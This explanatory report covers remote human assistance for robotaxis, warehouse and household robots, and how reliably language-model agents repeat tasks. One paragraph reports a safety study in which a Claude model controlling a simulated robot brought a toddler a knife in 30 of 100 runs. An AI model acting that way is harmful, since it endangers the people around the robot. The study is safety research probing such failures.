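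There are good arguments for this arrangement. Aurora points out that if its trucks don't accept remote steering or braking, an intruder can't drive them remotely either. Miller compares a car's request to a taxi driver radioing the dispatcher, and argues that the alternatives are worse, because a car that couldn't ask would either guess or freeze and block the road. TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, audited Waymo's remote assistance against industry best practices, and Waymo passed. The audit shows that Waymo has sensible procedures, but not how often its staff answer wrongly.

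The car's ability to reject advice is a safeguard when its own sensors can show that the advice is wrong. If an employee says that the left lane is open and there is a lorry in it, the car can detect the lorry and stay put. The safeguard is much weaker when the question is what something means. In Austin, the car requested help because its software could not determine whether the bus's signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

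A similar mistake had already happened in January 2024, when a Waymo car in San Francisco drove through a red light after an incorrect command from a remote employee, according to Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, apparently while reacting to the car. No injuries were reported.

Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* uses a thought experiment to argue that people who give this kind of advice are in effect driving. It starts with a shuttle that follows a fixed line along the road while an operator on board works only the accelerator and brake. This operator is clearly the driver. The operator then moves to a distant office, where two buttons, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals. Next, software makes most of the decisions and queries the operator only when its reading of a traffic light is uncertain. Finally,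 the operator's job title changes to "assistant". If the operator presses "go" at a red light, the shuttle enters the junction just as it would have before the change of title.

This is a strong argument about responsibility, because someone whose answer sends a car through a red light has helped to cause whatever follows, even if they didn't steer it. But the two jobs still differ in practice. A remote employee who presses "go" doesn't have to steer over a delayed video link, and the car can still brake for a pedestrian. Tesla's operators have to judge the width of an alley through cameras.

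Koopman would prefer to hold the manufacturer responsible for negligent driving whenever the computer is in charge, even if it is following bad advice. The company would then have a reason to train its staff well and to design questions that are hard to answer wrongly.

### Staff per car and questions per mile

Companies publish little about how many people do this work. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation that found 1.5 workers for every Cruise car, with interventions every few miles. Those figures date from 2023, and Cruise no longer runs robotaxis. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 people on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. These workers are in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

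These ratios aren't directly comparable, because Cruise's seems to count everyone employed and Waymo's counts only those on duty. Filling one post around the clock takes at least four full-time employees, so Waymo would need about 300 employees for its 70 posts, or one for every ten cars. Cruise still had about 15 times as many per car, but the published ratios differ by a factor of more than 60.

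Evidence from China is thinner. A reader's comment under Koopman's 2025 post repeats a webinar remark that Chinese operators now have more than ten cars per remote supervisor. Even if this is accurate, a supervisor who watches ten cars continuously has a different job from a Waymo employee who waits for questions.

Waymo doesn't appear to have published a newer staffing figure, although its fleet has grown. Its November recall covered 4,488 cars, which would be about 64 for each person on duty if there were still 70 people. Two weeks after publishing the figure of 70, Waymo declined to give San Francisco officials the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to SFCTA, the city's transport authority.

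The more useful number is how often the cars ask for help, and all seven companies refused to give it to Markey. Aurora replied only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility objected in its letter that its rate changes quickly as the technology improves, and that companies don't measure it in a standard way, so the numbers could be misleading. The second objection is partly fair, because a question about a dirty seat is very different from one about a red light, but companies could publish separate rates for each type of request.

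Koopman gives a better reason for caution, warning that pressure to reduce the number of requests can make cars less safe. If the public judges companies by how rarely their cars ask for help, engineers can improve that rate by making the cars guess more often. A published rate would therefore need to come with a measure of how often cars should have asked and didn't.

The number of employees per car doesn't show how often the cars ask for help. If each request takes an employee 30 seconds, 70 people can answer 8,400 requests an hour, or 2.8 for each of Waymo's 3,000 cars. Those cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour, so the staff could handle a request every 3 miles if they were busy all the time. If the cars asked only once every 300 miles, the same 70 people would be idle 99% of the time.

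Changes in the ratio are just as ambiguous. A company can have fewer staff per car because its cars need less help, because it answers each question faster, or because it lets passengers wait longer. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced legislation that would set reporting requirements for remote assistance and standards for delays and for the staff's location and qualifications.

### When every car asks at once

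A capacity of 2.8 requests per car per hour is more than enough if the cars' problems are independent. If each of the 3,000 cars asks one question an hour, at a random time, an average of 25 of the 70 employees will be busy, and there will rarely be more than 45 busy at once. A company can safely run such a service with far fewer people than cars, because roadworks that confuse one car don't affect a car across town.

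A power cut makes many cars ask for help at the same time and for the same reason. Suppose 1,000 cars are in an area with dark traffic lights, and each asks for confirmation after every two minutes of driving. Without delays, each car would send a question every two and a half minutes, for a total of 400 a minute. But 70 people can answer only 140 a minute, even if they ignore every other city.

The queue doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car doesn't send new questions. With 140 answers a minute shared among 1,000 cars, each car gets one answer about every 7.1 minutes. It spends two minutes driving and half a minute being helped, so it waits in the queue for the other 4.6. At any moment, around 650 cars are waiting at dark traffic lights for someone to look at their question.

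The company could avoid the queue by having at least 200 people available for this one city, but most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Alternatively, if the cars asked for help once every ten minutes of driving instead of every two, they would send about 95 questions a minute, and 70 people could answer them with almost no queue.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send an employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The company acknowledges that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that the resulting delays added to congestion in some places.

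*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car can stop several times, so the number of stalled cars may be lower, though some accounts treat the two as the same. The streets were also gridlocked, so some cars may have stopped for reasons other than an unanswered question. The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection can't send its question or receive an answer.

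People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's emergency workers moved at least two of the cars. SFCTA also reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The same surge also made Waymo slow to answer its hotline for emergency workers.

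Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars did have a suitable rule for dark signals and applied it thousands of times, but the instruction to ask for confirmation was also part of the system's design. Waymo had added it as a precaution early in its deployment, when its fleet was too small to send so many questions, and it had worked during smaller outages.

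Waymo responded by having its cars ask for help less often. It can now alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut. Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, told city officials in March that cars reaching dark traffic lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo says this information lets its cars cross these junctions more decisively.

Whether the change is safe depends on how often the confirmations had prevented a mistake. If employees had corrected one plan in 50, dropping 1,000 confirmations would let through about 20 bad decisions. If they had corrected one in 10,000, dropping 1,000 would probably let through none, and it would remove the risk of a wrong answer like the one in Austin. Waymo could calculate the correction rate from its records but hasn't published it.

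The new setting also helps only with dark traffic lights, and faster answers from remote employees can't recharge a car. Guillaud reports that fireworks and traffic jams in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 held up Waymo cars and drained many of their batteries. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that some had to be towed.

Koopman urges companies to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes, and to arrange ways to bring in extra remote staff at short notice. An earthquake could knock out traffic lights, block roads with debris and bring down the phone network at the same time, so cars would need help much more often and have fewer ways to request it. At the March hearing, San Francisco's supervisors asked when Waymo would have enough capacity to respond faster in an emergency, and the company's representatives declined to say.

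## Robots that handle objects

Human help is easier to arrange in a warehouse than on a street, because people already work near the robots and a stopped robot delays only its own queue. Robots that handle objects need this help often. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that puts products on shelves in an Amazon warehouse. The warehouse can hold more than a million different products. New ones arrive constantly, and the robot has only approximate weights and dimensions for them.

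The same product can also be easy or hard to handle depending on what is around it. A book is easy to pick up when it stands alone, but harder when it has fallen over, slid behind a box or stuck to the plastic bag beside it. Soft things change shape when a gripper touches them. On Amazon's shelves, elastic bands across the front of each bin hide part of the contents and can catch on an item as it goes in.

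Factories long avoided this variety by fixing the position of every part. A holder keeps each door panel at the same place and angle, so the robot can repeat a stored movement without finding the panel. This is a very strict operational design domain, which the factory enforces by building the robot's surroundings to suit it. Most robots still repeat narrow sequences that people program or teleoperate, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). Repeating a stored movement fails when something is out of place. In RetailWire's *Amazon’s Warehouse Robot Gains Human-Like Sense of Touch*, Amazon's Aaron Parness says industrial robots that touched something unexpected would "either emergency stop or smash through".

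### How a warehouse robot handles a failure

Amazon's robot, publicly called Vulcan, is intended to stow 80% of items at 300 an hour, according to Inbound Logistics (2025). A person first takes the items out of their crates, removes any that are damaged or unsuitable, such as liquids, and feeds the rest to three robots. Each robot has a buffer of 32 items, and its software scans the shelves and chooses an item, a bin and how to insert the item.

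Suppose it chooses a book and a bin crowded with bagged clothes. The arm slides a thin aluminium plank into the bin, sweeps the bags aside and measures the gap by touch. If the gap is too narrow, the book goes back to the buffer, and the software can later try an emptier bin or a different movement. If the gap is wide enough, small conveyor belts in the gripper push the book in. If the belts stall, or the gripper stays as wide as the book, the software registers that the book is still in the gripper and pulls it back. If the system can't turn an item the right way round, it can also send the item out for a person to stow.

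Hudson and colleagues had people check the results of 100,000 attempts:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85,859 |
| Item not stowed, but kept for another attempt | 9,311 |
| Something fell on the floor | 3,767 |
| Something was damaged | 244 |
| Other defect, such as an item sticking out | 819 |

In about two-thirds of the failures, the robot kept hold of the item and did no harm. Many of the drops had the same causes as these failures, but the robot didn't detect the problem in time. For example, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a bin and gave way so easily that the force sensors registered little. Attempts to put items into free space succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 67% when the robot had to sweep other things aside first.

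The robot also carries on after some problems it does detect. It failed to pull the elastic bands fully clear in 4.8% of attempts, and these failures caused 19% of the drops. Hudson and colleagues let it continue because 60% of such attempts still succeeded and each took only a few more seconds. They plan to replace this rule with a model that predicts when to give up.

In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour each, while people on the same floor stowed 243. At the rate in the table, each robot would drop something about ten times an hour, and presumably someone has to pick those items up. Amazon doesn't appear to have published how often Vulcan needs help. A person also handles every item before it reaches a robot. One person feeding three robots gets about 670 items an hour onto the shelves, nearly three times as many as one person working by hand.

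Amazon says that its Vulcan robot can handle about 75% of the types of item Amazon stores, and can pass the task to a person when it can't move an item. The 75% is a share of item types, whereas the 86% in the table is the success rate of single attempts on products that a person had already approved.

Another Amazon system, Robin, picks packages out of mixed piles. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) describes a model, trained on past picks, that estimates each possible grasp's chance of success so that the arm can prioritize the most promising ones. If a grasp fails, a robot like this can photograph the pile again and choose a different grasp. According to the paper, picking from piles has become reliable enough for large-scale use "with minimal human intervention", a phrase that doesn't specify whether a person has to help once an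 hour or once a week.

### Six exceptions an hour

Even a much more reliable robot would need regular help. A robot that makes 600 picks an hour with 99% success fails six times an hour. If each failure takes a person one minute to deal with, 20 such robots would keep two people fully occupied. At 99.9% success, the same 20 robots would need 12 minutes of help an hour, but a person would still have to be nearby all the time.

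Retries reduce these numbers only when the failure was partly bad luck. Suppose half the failures happen because a suction cup landed on a crease, and a second attempt fixes them. Exceptions then fall from six an hour to three. The other half might be net bags of oranges, which a suction cup can't hold however many times the robot tries. The robot needs a limit on attempts so that it sets these items aside instead of wasting time on them.

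A retry should also differ from the attempt that failed. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a simulated test in which a language model controlled a robot that had to put blocks into a box. The model succeeded in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without it. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed placement.

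### Training on mistakes and corrections

Engineers designed Vulcan's hardware for one job, whereas a general-purpose policy is a model that takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the shirt", and outputs movements for many tasks. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, as NVIDIA did for driving, and train it on demonstrations by people who control the robot remotely. These demonstrations rarely show how to recover from mistakes that only the robot makes.

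Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe how the company Physical Intelligence trains its policy on those mistakes. The policy first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. It then attempts a task repeatedly, and people record whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts an expert takes over to correct an error. A second model learns to estimate V, which is roughly minus the number of steps that the task still needs, with a large penalty for failure. The researchers use it to rate the robot's actions:

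advantage = rewards over the next N steps + V(after) − V(before)

Each step has a reward of −1. Suppose the second model predicts that a shirt will take another 100 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts another 30. The advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, so the robot is ahead of schedule. If the robot has dropped a sleeve and the model now predicts another 90 steps, the advantage is −40. The researchers label each action as good or bad according to its advantage, count all human corrections as good, and train the policy on all the data with the labels attached. When they run the policy, they give it the "good" label. The policy can therefore learn from bad attempts without copying them.

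On the hardest tasks, this roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled successes per hour. Success rates reached 90% or more for folding T-shirts and shorts, making espresso and most stages of assembling boxes. The T-shirts and shorts started in different positions in a basket, and the flattened boxes bent and stuck together. The success rate stayed below 90% on a more varied laundry task with 11 types of clothing, where the researchers measured success on button-up shirts, one of the hardest types.

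The robots needed hundreds of attempts in each round of training. For boxes, each of two rounds used 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. For T-shirts and shorts, each round used 300 attempts and no corrections, so the policy can improve from its own successes and failures alone.

Most of these results describe tasks that the robot had practised. The best evidence about new places and objects is a session of more than two hours in which it folded unfamiliar laundry in a home that was new to it. At 200 seconds an item, it would fold 36 items in two hours. Even if it folded all of them successfully, its true failure rate could still be as high as 8%, by the rule of three. Physical Intelligence has since published a newer model, π0.7, which *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) cites.

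The progress has surprised some robotics experts. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, one expert says that Physical Intelligence's robots insert keys and spread peanut butter using only cameras. The expert had expected these tasks to require a sense of force, which Vulcan relies on heavily.

### A car factory in November 2026

凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept for Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 on production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order needed on the line. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

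Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials, how long they took or the pace of the line. If there were 50 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from 87% to 99%. With 500, the range would be 94% to 97%. If the 96% applies to single brackets rather than whole containers, a container that needs ten brackets would be completely right only about 66% of the time.

The brackets were not new to the robot either. According to 科创板日报's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026), Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, says a few weeks of extra training improved performance markedly, and that it dropped only slightly on the real line. A few weeks is quick for a factory that would otherwise have to build a holder for every part, but the result is little evidence of how the robot would do with a part it has never handled.

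Google DeepMind's tests on more than 200 other tasks cover more variety. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists some large improvements over an earlier model: success rates rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Success on one task is a poor guide to success on a similar one. The previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36%, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

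### Language models in a simulated humanoid

General-purpose language models can also control robots without special training. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several of them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and objects. Details of the task also changed, such as the melody to play on a toy piano or the height of a shelf.

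GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded in every episode of three tasks: playing the piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. On the other seven, it succeeded in 31 of 70 episodes. Across all the models, only five dishes were put in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. The scenes changed in every task, so changing scenes alone can't explain these failures. Handling dishes and cloth seems to be the harder part, though simulation is also least reliable at modelling contact.

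新智元 reports a similar weakness. Four leading language models beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than the best specialised policy at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and lifted it properly only after a prompt to hold the handles.

Progress is fast, however. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, tracks five sets of robot tasks. The share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in the three months to November 2026. Language models now rank first and second in Playground's index. Still, 80% is a low bar for unattended work, because a robot attempting 600 picks an hour at that rate would fail 120 of them.

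### Household robots with human operators

NEO, a humanoid robot from the company 1X, faces these problems in the home. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, according to DroneXL (2025). When NEO can't do a chore, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset can control the robot to do it, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Owners schedule these sessions and choose which chores to include. NEO therefore doesn't have to detect that a chore is too hard for it, but scheduling won't help if the robot runs into trouble halfway through a chore it was supposed to know.

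This is teleoperation, and it takes far more labour than the remote assistance that self-driving cars use. Waymo had one person on duty for every 43 cars, whereas an operator who spends half an hour loading a dishwasher can't help anyone else during that time.

The sessions also produce training data. The robot records what its cameras see and how the operator moves its body, which is what a policy needs to learn from a demonstration. These recordings concentrate on chores that the robot can't yet do, so they avoid a weakness of driving logs, which mostly record ordinary driving. But Scientific American's expert says that teaching a robot a task takes hundreds of demonstrations. 1X could easily collect that many of loading a dishwasher in different homes, but it might never collect enough of winding a grandfather clock. Operators could have to keep doing that chore unless the robot can work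 it out from related ones.

Sacra's *1X Teleoperated Home Robot Service*, an investor research report, describes this arrangement as increasingly standard among humanoid makers. Sacra expects operators to move from doing whole chores to handling rare situations. A falling rate of human intervention would be good evidence of this shift, but published figures are hard to find. OODA Loop notes that 1X hadn't specified which functions would work at launch without human help.

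The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that developers report intervention rates alongside success rates, safety incidents and how often robots recover from failures. For a household robot, developers would need to report the intervention rate for each chore, because owners may give a better robot harder work. The overall rate could then stay the same while the robot improves at every chore it already does.

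### Cheap mistakes and scarce data

Robots have far less data to learn from than self-driving cars. Physical Intelligence's tens of thousands of hours of data cover many tasks and robot bodies, while Waymo's researchers used about 447,000 hours for driving alone. A car also records useful data whenever someone drives it, but people don't normally wash dishes by operating a robot, so developers have to pay for most demonstrations. Household robots also meet unfamiliar tasks as well as unfamiliar surroundings, whereas a car only has to drive where its passengers want to go.

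A robot's mistakes usually do little damage. Falls caused just over a quarter of the damage in Amazon's 100,000 attempts, or roughly one damaged item for every 60 drops. Robots can therefore learn from real-world failures more than driverless cars can, since a car that experimented with risky turns could injure pedestrians. Amazon made its Vulcan robot try riskier placements up to 5% of the time to collect training data, and Physical Intelligence lets its robots spoil shirts and boxes for the same reason.

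Mistakes become more serious when a robot works around people, especially if it handles knives or hot pans. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, had five Claude models control a simulated robot in everyday situations. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this isn't an estimate of how often it would happen in a home. When the researchers described the same situations in text, the models nearly always behaved safely. In the simulation, the models often failed to understand what was around the robot, and a model that hasn't recognised the toddler or the knife can't apply its knowledge that toddlers shouldn't have knives.

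## How reliably language-model agents repeat a task

A language-model agent can complete a task on one attempt and fail the same task on the next. A shop's refund agent might work out the right refund for an expired gift card today and the wrong one tomorrow. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Even without that randomness, small differences in how busy servers do their arithmetic can change the output. One changed word can then change how the agent handles the rest of the task.

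Two measures separate succeeding once from succeeding every time. Best-of-k, usually written pass@k, is the share of tasks an agent completes in at least one of k attempts. The stricter pass^k is the share it completes in all k. Consider two imaginary agents that each succeed in 60% of their attempts at 100 tasks. Agent A always completes the same 60 tasks and always fails the other 40, while agent B has a 60% chance on every task:

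| | Average success | Best of 5 (pass@5) | All of 5 (pass^5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 99% | 8% |

A company could use agent A safely by giving the other 40 tasks to people, but it would have to check every result from agent B.

Real agents fall in between. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5, a 2025 model, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. As k grows, its pass^k on these tasks would fall towards a third, and its best-of-k would rise towards two-thirds.

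A few repeats of a task are weak evidence of how reliably an agent does it. At 95% confidence, an agent that succeeds five times out of five could still fail up to 45% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time would take about 300 successes in a row, by the rule of three.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing the task is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to about 90%, and raising it to 99% requires about 99.99% per step.

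Checking and retrying steps can greatly raise the success rate. Suppose the agent checks each step and redoes it once if it finds an error. If the check catches 90% of errors and the second try is right 99% of the time, success over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. If the check catches only half of the errors, success rises to about 60%. If it catches 90% but half of those errors recur on the second try, success is only about 58%. Errors are likely to recur when the agent has misunderstood the instructions, much as a robot's suction cup keeps failing to grip a net bag of oranges.

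Retrying also requires a step that the agent can undo. An agent can't make five payments to a supplier and keep only the correct one, so best-of-k is a poor measure of how well it handles payments. Best-of-k is a fair measure when the agent writes a program that must pass a set of tests, because the tests can pick out the attempt that worked.

The assumption that every step has the same error rate can also be wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of calculations in which each step used the previous result. When a chain had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them right in only 573. A further experiment showed that most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

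When Zhao instead gave the model the second half as a separate task, with the correct starting value, its error rate fell back to about that of the short chain. Splitting a long job into shorter ones may therefore help, if something can check each result before the next job starts. But the calculations were artificial and the model had no tools, so the effect could be larger or smaller for agents doing real work.

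### Time horizons and the constant-hazard model

METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it, regardless of how long the agent takes. It fits a curve to an agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score them.

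Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its chance of completing a task of length t is

success = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. Engineers call the chance of failing in the next moment the hazard, so this is a constant-hazard model. It would hold if a task were a long sequence of equally risky steps, all of which had to succeed. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

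Under this model, the longest task an agent can complete with 99% success is about 1/69 of its 50% horizon. A 50% horizon of 16 hours corresponds to about 5 hours at 80% success, 14 minutes at 99% and 1.4 minutes at 99.9%. If horizons double every seven months, as Ord assumed, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With the four-month doubling time in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the delay would be about two years.

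METR does estimate horizons at 80%. The table compares a model that Ord discusses with GPT-5, whose figures tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays from METR, and with Claude Opus 4.6, from a METR note on modelling assumptions (METR (2026)):

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
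| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | A little over 1 hour | About 0.1 |

The figure for Opus 4.6, from early 2026, is very uncertain because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

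ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change the doubling time.

### Do the data fit?

If the hazard were constant, the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, but the ratio is lower for all three models. Part of the gap comes from METR's curve, which flattens when an agent fails a few very easy tasks. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, which raised the ratio to about 0.25.

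Ord changed position in 2026 after work by Gus Hamilton, concluding that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on. Hamilton fitted curves equivalent to 2^(−(t/h)^κ), where the hazard is constant if κ = 1 and declines if κ is lower. Zhao reports that Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models.

A declining hazard makes the 99% horizon even shorter for a given 50% horizon, because more of the risk comes at the start. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 99% horizon would be about 9 minutes if κ = 0.9 and 50 seconds if κ = 0.6.

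Zhao proves that these curves can't show whether the hazard declines within a task. Suppose the hazard is constant in every task, but half of the tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half 16 hours. Average success is 73% for one-hour tasks and 36% for eight-hour tasks. If the average hazard had stayed at its first-hour level, only 8% of eight-hour attempts would succeed. The difference between 36% and 8% comes entirely from averaging easy and hard tasks together.

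In METR's data, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Another analysis that Zhao cites found that the 50% horizon for succeeding on all four attempts was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for succeeding on a single attempt. It would be four times shorter if all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the hazard were constant. So an agent's failures cluster in particular tasks more than Ord's original model implies.

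A more direct problem with the 14-minute figure is that shortening a job from 30 minutes to 14 might do little for reliability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. And if an agent fails 2% of even the easiest tasks, it can't reach 99% reliability on tasks of any length.

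METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The 14-minute figure is best treated as an illustration of how much shorter a high-reliability horizon can be than the headline horizon.

### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They tested the models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

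They ran each task five times and defined twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency covers whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use similar actions, take them in a similar order and cost similar amounts.
- Robustness covers how much accuracy survives broken tools, changed data formats and reworded requests.
- Predictability covers how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
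- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm the violations could do.

A task's outcome consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Five successes out of five attempts score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the researchers wanted a measure that doesn't depend on ability.

The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. It rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcomes remained inconsistent in all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order.

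The newer agents could have produced these results even if they failed less often than the old ones. An agent that goes from never completing a task to completing it four times out of five is more useful, but its consistency score on that task falls from 1 to 0.36. Consistency of outcomes also makes up only a ninth of the overall score, which includes variation in cost and in the choice of actions. A company that wants dependable results would learn more from pass^5. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately until accuracy is nearly perfect, because two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways.

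### What an agent's confidence is worth

Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Older models were often overconfident. Newer ones, particularly Claude models, were much better calibrated.

An agent can be perfectly calibrated without showing its owner which results to check. It could, for example, succeed on 70% of tasks and report 70% confidence in every one. To pick out likely failures, the owner needs the agent to be more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, which the researchers call discrimination. Selective prediction also depends on discrimination, which generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

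The tasks may explain the difference. In τ-bench, the simulated customer's replies can reveal a mistake, whereas a GAIA agent that finds a plausible but wrong web page may get no such warning. The ratings also came only after each task ended, which would be too late to stop a mistaken payment.

### Writing rules for known mistakes

A developer can also make an agent more repeatable without changing the model. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) studied failures on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. They then wrote rules that intervene when an agent reaches a state that preceded earlier failures. In one task, the agent started a server, confirmed that it worked and finished. But the server shut down when the agent's session ended, so the grader found nothing running. Under the new rule, the agent received an instruction to restart the server in a separate session and test it again.

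Agarwal and Jain co-founded Failproof AI, which develops the software that applies these rules, so they have a financial interest in the results. They tried the rules on three versions of GPT-5.6, with two attempts at each of 87 tasks:

| Model | At least one success (pass@2) | Two successes (pass^2) |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 69.0% → 72.4% | 50.6% → 54.0% |
| Terra | 73.6% → 80.5% | 55.2% → 60.9% |
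| Sol | 86.2% → 87.4% | 64.4% → 73.6% |

Sol was the strongest of the three. With the rules, the number of tasks it completed on both attempts rose by eight, but the number it completed at least once rose by only one, so the rules mostly helped it repeat what it could already do. They also raised its costs by 48%, because they were triggered on 81 of the 87 tasks.

A controlled experiment tested whether the content of the rules mattered. On 14 tasks that the rules for Terra covered, Terra succeeded in 17 of 28 attempts with the rules and 11 without them. It succeeded in 10 when given a generic instruction to review its work at the same moments as the rules, 11 when told to verify its result on every task, and 12 when asked to reconsider its solution. The rules' advantage over the generic review was 25 percentage points, but with so few tasks the 95% interval was wide, from 7 to 46 points,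 and a second statistical test fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

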